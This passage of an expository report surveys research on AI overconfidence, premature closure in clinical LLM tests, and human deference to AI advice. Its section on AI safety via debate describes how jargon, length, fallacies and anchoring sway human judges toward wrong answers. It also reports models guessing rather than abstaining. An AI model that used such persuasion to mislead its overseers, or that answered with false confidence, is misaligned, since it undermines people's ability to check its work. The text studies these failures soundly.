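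Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, all of them wrong, and two also named the wrong university. A person who offers that much detail has usually seen the document, so a reader may take the detail as evidence. Someone who asked several times might notice the answer change, as it did with the birthday, but most people presumably ask once.

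A model's written reasoning can also look sound when its answer is wrong. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. For 17 of the models, it also graded the reasoning written on the way to each diagnosis, and 91% of these records met a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. Yet across all 32 models, fewer than half of the diagnoses were fully correct. Models with higher reasoning scores did tend to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.56, although the abstract describes the two as "decorrelated"). A correlation across models helps someone choose a model, but it doesn't help them identify which of that model's answers to doubt.

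A model may have information about its own uncertainty that its prose doesn't convey. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. So part of the problem is getting this information to the person who needs it.

### Wrong, overconfident or too quick to answer

Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and how often the answers are right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, then for every level of confidence *t*:

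**share of answers that are right, among those given with confidence *t* = *t***

Such a model can still be wrong, like the rain forecaster on a dry day. A model is overconfident if it assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time.

A model can also answer when it should ask a question or abstain, even if its confidence is accurate. Suppose a model correctly gives a diagnosis a 40% chance but recommends treatment for it when one more blood test would settle the matter. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses premature closure to illustrate the difference between "semantic" miscalibration, which is unjustified confidence in a claim, and "metacognitive" miscalibration, which is poor judgement about whether to answer, ask or seek help. The two need not occur together, because developers may have trained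 a model to respond even when its confidence is low.

Their framework has two further categories. "Probabilistic" miscalibration means failing to follow a distribution the user specified. For example, when people asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 10, it could answer 7 more than 60% of the time. "Distributional" miscalibration means reducing a wide range of valid answers to a few typical ones, as a diagnostic model would if it kept proposing common diseases and left out rarer ones.

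One objection is that these failures have different causes and need different remedies, so a shared name adds little. Hu and colleagues reply that separate fixes do not correct the model's poor representation of its own uncertainty. But they also say that the framework is for diagnosing failures and does not claim a single cause. That more modest claim is easier to accept and is useful for hybrid decision systems. An accurate confidence score would help a doctor who faces an overconfident model, but it would do less for a doctor whose model failed to request information about the patient's medication.

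Good calibration doesn't guarantee that people will catch most of a model's wrong answers. A model that is right 80% of the time could attach "80%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but those scores wouldn't help a person decide which answers to check. For that, the model's confidence also has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

Buyers can rarely find out how well a model does on either count. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration measurements in later reports on major models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of those reports gave accuracy on factual questions, which doesn't show whether the models' confidence was justified.

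### Choosing an answer when none is right

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested premature closure using 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams. They removed the correct option from 250 of them and told the models they could abstain if no option was appropriate. On those 250, the five models still chose an answer 55% to 81% of the time. On a similar test built from African medical questions, the range was 53% to 82%.

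They also used 861 realistic health conversations from a benchmark called HealthBench. These included questions that lacked important details, urgent cases and questions that a model could properly answer straight away. On average, the models gave inappropriate answers to about 30% of them. Doctors wrote a further 191 requests to provoke unsafe answers, and the models responded inappropriately to an average of 78% of these. In one, the user described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

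The researchers ran every test again with a safety prompt that instructed the model to abstain, express uncertainty or recommend urgent care where appropriate. Each table cell gives the percentage of premature answers first without the safety prompt, then with it.

| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | HealthBench | Requests written to provoke errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
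| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |

The prompt helped every model on every test. Four of the five models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions that had a correct option. Grok 3 improved most on the unanswerable questions but lost more accuracy on the answerable ones. On health questions that contained enough information, the models did not become more likely to ask for clarification or refer the patient elsewhere.

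No model was consistently the most cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to choose an answer when none was right but the least likely to go along with the provocative requests, a difference that a single score for premature closure would hide.

Whether a question contained signs of danger mattered even more. When a question lacked details, the models answered prematurely an average of 19% of the time if it contained such signs and 81% of the time if it seemed harmless. Handler and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to recognise explicit danger better than missing information. That would be a problem in an ordinary clinic, where many complaints are vague and seem minor.

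The 81% probably overstates the harm, though. The researchers counted any direct answer without a clarifying question as premature in these cases, but in their standard prompt they had asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". When a patient described recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave interim advice and recommended follow-up care. The answer met few of the doctors' criteria, but some patients might have found it useful.

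The study as a whole has other limits. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged the open-ended answers, and both were among the models tested. The main results use GPT-5.4's judgements, and GPT-5.4 did best on HealthBench. The two judges agreed fairly well, but they could make the same mistakes. Removing the right option from an exam question is also artificial, since people expect exam questions to have one. No doctors took the tests, so the study can't show whether models settle on an answer earlier than people do.

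### Asking too little, or in the wrong direction

Braitsch and colleagues tested whether models could gather evidence in blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to planning long-term treatment, and the model could request test results and other information one item at a time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when they often stopped after one or two requests. They left out molecular results that matter for choosing a treatment.

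Models that obtained more of the information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that asking more would have improved the others, since a better model may both ask more and diagnose better. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, its final one was too in about two-thirds of cases. The models differed widely in this. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight such diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. The researchers name premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) among the dominant errors, but the graders identified reasoning errors of any kind in only 9% of the records they examined.

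*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the difficulty of diagnosing patients who could have up to four conditions at once. Each model played the doctor and could ask a simulated patient up to 20 questions. None named exactly the right set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews. This standard is strict, because one extra diagnosis makes an otherwise correct answer count as wrong. Even when patients had a single condition, GPT-5.6 met this standard in only 27% of interviews in one group of cases and 18% in the other.

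A separate experiment shows more clearly how a second condition gets missed. Each patient had two equally severe conditions, and the interview opened with symptoms of one of them. GPT-5.6 diagnosed that condition about twice as often as the other. When the researchers made it continue to 20 questions, it still averaged only 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions, and most of the diagnoses it added were wrong. The extra questions didn't help much because they stayed close to its first idea, so stopping early was not the main problem.

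The missing information was only part of the problem. Even with the complete record, GPT-5.6 named the exact set in only 11% of cases in the first group and 21% in the second. The first group's records contained enough information to identify most of the sets, since a simple statistical model could recover between 79% and 99% of them. The patients were synthetic, though, and the statistical model had presumably learned the regularities used to create them, so a human doctor might not have done nearly as well.

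### How often models do this in late 2026

The problem has shrunk considerably on difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, which is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. When the original version launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), meaning they were right barely more often than they were wrong.

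By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was answering 79% of the questions correctly, with a net score of 67, which means it got about 12% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9%. The company had removed questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than the increase in scores.

Newer models have not always guessed less, even when they knew more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But when it did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 72.6% of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 63.6%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score did not change. Fable 5.2 improved by giving wrong answers to about 57% (12 out of 21) of the questions it did not get right, but it still answered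 wrongly more often than it declined.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon give a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases, so models can learn to hold back, at least on factual questions. But the rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest rate, at 8%.

Some other failures have become rarer. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while DeepSeek R1, which works through the letters one by one, counts reliably. Braitsch and colleagues found that models seldom invented clinical facts when they had a patient's record to work from.

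There is less evidence that models have improved at noticing when a question lacks crucial details, or at looking for a second explanation. The studies of those failures tested models up to GPT-5.6, and stronger models have since been released, so 55% to 81% is not a current rate. But a benchmark of factual questions can't show that the newer models are better at this, because each question contains everything needed to answer it.

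## Does status decide whom people defer to?

People who can't check an answer can still consider who gave it. A patient who knows no medicine can tell a consultant from a student, and following the consultant is usually quicker and safer than trying to work out which of them is right. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* cites evidence that people give more weight to advisers who are reliable, confident or expert, but often make too little use of good advice. So deference can be sensible, and some people would do better to defer more.

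Suppose the senior doctor is the better judge in four out of five pairs of doctors, and the better judge is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. A patient who always follows the senior doctor gets the right answer 86% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70%), compared with 80% for a patient who picks at random. Following seniority means choosing the worse judge in one pair in five, but the patient may have nothing better to go on. If seniority stops predicting skill, perhaps because the hospital starts promoting people for long service, following the senior doctor becomes no better than picking at random, and the patient can't easily notice the change.

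Deference misleads people when the signs of competence are unreliable, as fluent writing is when it comes from a language model.

### How status becomes influence

Status characteristics theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed from the 1960s onwards, explains how people working on a shared task come to defer to some members. Some characteristics are specific, such as known skill at the task, while others are diffuse, such as age, sex or occupation, and carry expectations of general ability. When members differ on a diffuse characteristic, they tend to treat it as relevant unless something shows that it isn't. They expect more of the higher-status member, often without realising it, so that member gets more chances to speak and more credit for the same remarks. When two members disagree, the one with lower status is more likely to give way.

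In the standard experiment, two people who can't see each other judge which of two nearly identical patterns contains more white. Each gives a first answer, sees what is supposedly the partner's answer, and then gives a final one. The experimenters make the partner appear to disagree on most rounds and count how often people stick with their own answer:

**P(stay) = *m* + *q* × (expectation for self − expectation for partner)**

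Here *m* is how often people stay with their own answer when they consider the partner their equal, and *q* is how strongly a difference in expectations affects them. In 1968 James Moore told junior-college students that their partner attended either Stanford University or a high school. The students gave way more often to the supposed Stanford partner, although attending Stanford has no obvious connection with judging patterns.

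The equation includes both people's standing, so an adviser who sways a novice may not sway an expert. It omits whether the adviser is right. Berger's theory is about people, though, and only experiments can show whether it extends to machines.

### Rank in hospitals and cockpits

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man phone 22 American nurses during their shifts and pose as a doctor they had never met. He told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The pills were actually harmless, but the label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital policy did not allow doctors to order drugs by phone. All but one of the nurses set out to give the drug, and an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse.

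Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried to repeat the result in 1977. Their caller used the name of a surgeon on the hospital's staff and ordered too much Valium, a drug the nurses knew. Only 2 of 18 were prepared to give it. We can't tell which difference between the studies mattered. The most obvious is that these nurses could check the order against their own knowledge, while Hofling's had never heard of the drug. But they were also free to consult colleagues, and eleven years had passed. We also don't know how far the nurses in 1966 believed the doctor. Some may have doubted the dose and been afraid to say so, which would be obedience rather than deference.

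In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in about 80% of them, although captains and first officers usually take turns flying. In 31 of the accidents, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge an error properly. This is what we would expect if captains readily correct their juniors and juniors hesitate to correct captains. But captains may also take the controls on harder flights, and a review of accidents leaves out the flights on which a junior spoke up and nothing went wrong.

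Captains and doctors have power over their juniors as well as a reputation for knowing more. A machine can't take offence or write a bad appraisal, so people who defer to one presumably do so because they think it is more likely to be right, or because somebody with power backs its use.

### The same advice under different labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of a source by giving people identical advice and changing only the name on it. Susanne Gaube and colleagues did this in *Do as AI say* (2021) with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in emergency or internal medicine, who read chest X-rays accompanied by written advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, including some that was deliberately wrong, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

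The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, while the other doctors did not. But wrong advice made both groups less accurate whether or not it was labelled as coming from AI, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice gave them no visible protection.

In other experiments, people have followed advice more closely when told it came from a machine. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph and then showed them an estimate. People moved 45% of the way towards it on average if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. Sometimes a label makes no difference. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* describes an online study with predictive models whose inputs had been selected by an expert, by an algorithm or by both. The 216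 participants liked the combination best, but their preferences did not correlate with how much they relied on the advice. When the researchers randomly assigned a new group to the three kinds of model, reliance did not differ significantly between them. People did rely more on advice about medicine than about sport.

Machines don't hold a fixed rank in these results. Status characteristics theory would predict this, since people may think a computer is good at estimating weights but bad at something else. *Me vs. the machine?* reports that people preferred human advice on nine of ten topics, most strongly on dating, and preferred AI advice only on technology and software.

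The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how far people will follow a machine once it has some standing. After the ten correct suggestions that established the system's credibility, 27 radiologists read 40 more mammograms, 12 of which the supposed AI put in the wrong diagnostic category. The table shows how often each group chose the right category.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right (keep rate) | Suggestion wrong (catch rate) | All 40 |
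|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The last column comes from the formula for pair accuracy, with a machine that is right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than they would have by accepting every suggestion, and there were only five of them. They caught about twice as many errors as the others without rejecting more of the correct suggestions, so their experience made them better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just less willing to accept advice. The experiment shows that radiologists followed wrong advice they believed came from AI, but not that they followed it because of the AI label, since nobody received the same suggestions from a supposed colleague.

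### What people say about AI advice and what they do with it

Much of the evidence that people resist machines concerns whom they choose to consult. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. One task was to use business students' applications to predict how well they would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human forecaster.

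People who would rather consult a person than an AI may still follow the AI's advice about as closely as a person's. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested this in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, described in the Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026). Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then decided how much to invest, with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. They moved about as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less.

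Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, gives figures from two experiments of this kind, with 138 and 578 people. The measure was the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) / (advised amount − first amount)**

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. In the first experiment the average was 0.43. If the adviser was about as good a judge as the participants, and their errors were independent, the participants should normally have moved halfway, to 0.5, so they were not especially gullible. The researchers did not test whether the advice was good.

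The preference for humans was also slight, averaging 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human adviser. This may be why a typical participant's preference made little difference. People with strong preferences did give more weight to the adviser they preferred. Musso (2024), in an abstract with the same title, reports this exception but still suggests that preferring advice and using it are "independent of each other", which is a little overstated. Mild distaste for AI does not seem to make people rely less on its advice, but strong distaste may.

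Preferences also change when people see the advice itself. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which nearly 650 people considered an ethical dilemma. Of those who only said whom they would ask, 72% did not want a computer's advice. That share was 53% among people who read a human's answer and an AI's with the sources named, and 46% among those who read them with the sources hidden. Reading the answers therefore made more difference than hiding the sources. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports something similar for health advice. People found the advice more credible from a nurse, but its content often mattered more than its source.

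Trust in the human adviser affects stated preferences too. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* summarises research in which participants trusted medical professionals more than financial ones and preferred human experts more strongly in health care than in finance. Yet they changed their judgements by similar amounts in response to AI in both fields.

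Other studies find that the source does affect behaviour. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans and found that an analyst's forecast changed participants' expectations of investment returns less, and seemed less credible to them, if the analyst had used AI. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment in which a bank's customers followed AI-based investment advice more when a human banker was involved, largely because a person's involvement made the advice more appealing. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises a meta-analysis which found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but rate AI advice just as highly when they are only judging it.

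That last finding counts against the view that people distrust AI only in what they say. The source may matter most when people know little else about the advice. Musso's participants received advice over 26 or 32 rounds, which gave them time to get used to their adviser and could have weakened the label's effect. This is a guess, and no single experiment here tests it.

Machines can also change people's decisions without an advantage from status. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as effective when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed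 the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers paid to persuade had significantly less effect. The humans and the chatbot wrote their own messages, so the difference may reflect what they wrote rather than what people thought of them.

People who say they distrust AI may therefore still follow it, so a survey of attitudes is a poor test of whether staff will catch a machine's errors. Hofling's study gave early evidence that such answers can be unreliable, since most of the nurses who only imagined the phone call expected to refuse the order.

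### Sounding like an expert

A machine can signal status by sounding expert as well as by carrying a label. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied a proposal for supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend. They tested several ways of making an argument more persuasive without making it more correct.

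The researchers staged debates about four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. A model then rewrote one side's arguments using technical jargon, greater length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick close to the first information they receive. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of 369 people read one debate and named a culprit, earning an extra 50 cents for a correct answer. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

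| Rewritten with | Shift towards the rewritten side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |
| Greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The four rewrites clearly worked when taken together, but none had a statistically significant effect alone, and the researchers found no evidence that one worked better than another. Adding jargon is the rewrite closest to status, and the results are consistent with it having no effect or shifting one verdict in six. The result for length is also hard to interpret because the longer versions contained an extra supporting reason, which might reasonably persuade a careful reader.

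Everyday jargon probably persuades less than these figures suggest. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the rewritten side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out that the jargon was empty, as a real opponent could.

Speaking order had a larger effect than any of the rewrites. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% identified which side the researchers had manipulated. Those people chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them, but they named the manipulated side after giving their verdict, so some may have just named the side they had rejected.

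For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) matched 23 experienced quiz players with 16 AI agents in a trivia tournament. The agents' coherence and understanding of the question predicted whether they were right, but the players put more trust in superficial features such as quotations.

### When the user is the expert

The players in that tournament were experts, and they knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp". Each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw suggestions from two agents and gave a final answer. Teams working with the agents did better than teams or agents alone. Their more common mistake was rejecting correct suggestions. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to adopt one, and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases. The most skilled teams were especially likely to be overconfident in their first answer when one of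 the agents agreed with it.

In another part of the game, the agents could answer without permission, but teams could mute them. With no reputations to go by, teams judged the agents mainly by their recent accuracy. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost useful answers. Players could also be unforgiving. When a clue mentioned a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent for the rest of the game. This resembles the aversion Dietvorst and colleagues found, although it may be sensible to mute an agent that is so confidently wrong.

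Logg and colleagues also found that national-security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. But we can't conclude that experts generally reject good advice, because the very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch study accepted correct suggestions as often as the beginners did. One difference is that the radiologists were reading mammograms, a task they knew, while the forecasters' general standing may have given them confidence on questions outside their field.

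Junior staff, by contrast, tend to defer too much, particularly if a senior colleague has endorsed the machine. On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida jet began its take-off from Washington in a snowstorm. Ice had blocked sensors in the engines, so the gauges showed much more thrust than the engines were producing. The first officer, who was flying, said several times that something wasn't right. The captain disagreed, and the first officer wavered, saying "maybe it is". The captain continued the take-off, and the aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac, killing 78 people. The Safety Board's list of causes included the captain's failure to stop when the first officer drew attention to the readings.

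The first officer had to contradict both an instrument and his captain, and one accident can't show which influenced him more. A trainee radiologist is in a similar position if the head of department chose the software and speaks highly of it. Status characteristics theory suggests that the endorsement would make the trainee less likely to stick with a correct reading, because it raises the trainee's expectations of the software. The experiments described here can't confirm this, since none compared juniors whose seniors had endorsed a machine with juniors whose seniors had not. Researchers could test it by showing two groups of trainees the same wrong outputs and telling only one group that their consultant relies on the software.

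## Why do people stop looking once they have an answer?

A doctor who ignores everyone else's opinion can still go wrong by settling too soon on their own idea. Researchers knew about this problem, called premature closure, from studies of medical mistakes long before doctors could consult chatbots.

For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Mark Graber and colleagues examined 100 cases of diagnostic error, which they found through autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The most common single cause was premature closure, which means that doctors stopped considering alternatives once they had a diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was rarely the problem, so many of these doctors could probably have thought of the right diagnosis if they had kept looking.

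Premature closure was seldom the only cause, though. The researchers counted an average of 5.9 contributing factors per case, excluding seven cases in which nobody was at fault. Problems such as poor communication or inefficient procedures contributed to 65% of the cases.

Experience doesn't necessarily stop doctors from settling on an answer too soon. Ely, Graber and Croskerry, physicians who proposed diagnostic checklists, argue that doctors rely on fast, well-practised thinking for much of their work. When a case seems familiar, they feel comfortable with their first thoughts and can become overconfident. A beginner who doesn't recognise the case may have to keep looking.

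### Closure, anchoring and deference

A case review by Mull and colleagues lists premature closure, anchoring and "blind obedience" as separate errors. All three can produce the same wrong diagnosis, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a man has chest pain after a heavy meal, and his doctor thinks of heartburn. If she sends him home without testing his heart, she has closed prematurely on her own idea. If she orders the test but dismisses an abnormal result because she still suspects heartburn, she has kept looking but anchored on her first impression. If she accepts the diagnosis because a senior colleague suggested it, she has deferred to the colleague.

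People can also defer after a thorough search. Some trainee radiologists categorised an image correctly but then chose the next step to fit the AI's estimate. Language models can anchor on their first idea without stopping early, as GPT-5.6 did when it used its extra questions to pursue that idea.

People often defer too readily to a colleague or a machine and also stop searching too early, because the same answer can lead to both errors. Researchers who record only the final decision usually can't distinguish the two.

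### The need for closure

*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) proposes that people can stop looking early because of a need for closure, a desire for definite knowledge about something. They want an answer as soon as possible, so they seize on an early one, and they want it to last, so they freeze on it and resist reopening the question.

Some people have a stronger need for closure than others. *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) introduced a questionnaire that measures this need through traits such as a preference for order, discomfort with ambiguity and decisiveness. Circumstances can also increase the need, so a normally patient person may accept the first plausible answer when a deadline is close.

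A chatbot can give a definite answer within seconds. If the theory is right, people with a strong need for closure should be especially ready to accept that answer.

### When "I don't know" disappears

Saying "I don't know" is the simplest way to leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still say it when they can consult an AI. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. They could always decline to answer.

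The researchers wanted the AI's advice to be wrong, so that they could separate the effect of having an answer from the benefit of having a good one. They chose details that people seldom describe online and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. (Three stronger models often answered correctly, but all of them failed on the hardest question, about a character's car.)

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions and those with it declined 3%.

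The other three experiments also tested incentives. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. The table shows the results of the last two experiments, first without AI and then with it.

| AI advice | Incentives | "I don't know" | Correct |
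|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Displayed automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Displayed automatically | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Displaying the advice had about the same effect as letting people request it. One reason may be that people who could request it did so for most questions, an average of 5.3 out of six without incentives.

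The AI turned some "I don't know" responses into wrong guesses, and it must also have led some people to give up a correct answer that they knew or would have guessed. In the first row of the table, the share of wrong answers rose from about 40% to 88%. Thirty points of that increase came from fewer people declining to answer, and the other 17 came from a fall in correct answers.

People who saw the advice automatically and had no incentives may have copied almost all of it. They scored 7%. One or two of the 18 recorded answers would have counted as correct (one said that the turtle was green), so a person who copied every answer would have scored between 6% and 11% on average.

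Confidence moved in the opposite direction from accuracy. In the third experiment, without incentives, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 among people without AI and 75.9 among those with it. With incentives, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, a news report by Constantin (2026), says that incentives "barely helped". That is fair for "I don't know" answers, which rose by only a few points. But in the last experiment, incentives doubled the accuracy of people who saw the advice, from 7% to 14%. When the advice was optional, incentives also led people to request it less often, for about 4.5 questions instead of 5.3.

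Even so, people with incentives and optional advice gave so many wrong answers that they would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions under the payment rule. People without AI would have lost about three cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

The experiments don't show how people behave when the AI is usually right, in which case fewer "I don't know" answers would often be an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere, so the results show that people were more willing to commit to an answer, but not how much they searched first.

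### An assistant that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an assistant that was wrong on about half the trials, so their results show both what people gain from right answers and lose from wrong ones. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

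Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no AI. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These last two figures are the pair's keep and catch rates, so we can calculate how accurate the AI must be for access to do no harm on average:

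**71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) = 45.8, so *a* = 14.3/39.5 ≈ 0.36**

People therefore do about as well with the AI as without it when it is right about 36% of the time. If it were right half the time, they would solve about 51% of the puzzles, about five percentage points more than without it, even though they would catch fewer than a third of its errors.

The figures include people who never opened the chat. Participants opened it on only about 53% of trials, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. If they did as well on the other trials as the group without AI, they must have solved about 92% of the puzzles when they used the chat and it was right, and 19% when it was wrong. The break-even point hardly changes, but the gap between the two rates grows from about 40 points to 73. On this estimate, the performance of people who use the AI depends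 nearly twice as much on whether it is right as the overall figures suggest.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% overstates how much the AI misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants without AI failed to solve 54% of the puzzles. By the estimate above, those who consulted the AI when it was wrong failed on about 81%, so the AI accounts for roughly 27 percentage points of that failure rate.

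Access to the AI also raised people's confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, from 65.3% to 77.0%, about twice the gain in accuracy. Their confidence didn't fall significantly as the AI gave more wrong answers.

The first experiment included a questionnaire on the need for closure. As the theory would predict, people who scored higher were more likely to adopt the AI's answers once they had opened the chat. But they didn't open it more often, and their accuracy was not significantly different. They may have accepted more of both its correct and incorrect answers, in which case the gains and losses could cancel out. The evidence for the link with adoption was also fairly weak (p = 0.036), and the researchers ran many such tests.

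In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which should have increased their need for closure. But they opened the chat slightly less often than people without a time limit. They followed its wrong answers about as often, 72% of the time compared with 75%. The deadline seems mainly to have made it harder to work out the right answer after rejecting the wrong one.

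In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and entry to a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without incentives or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how many puzzles each group solved and how accurate the AI would have to be for access to it to break even.

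| Group | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

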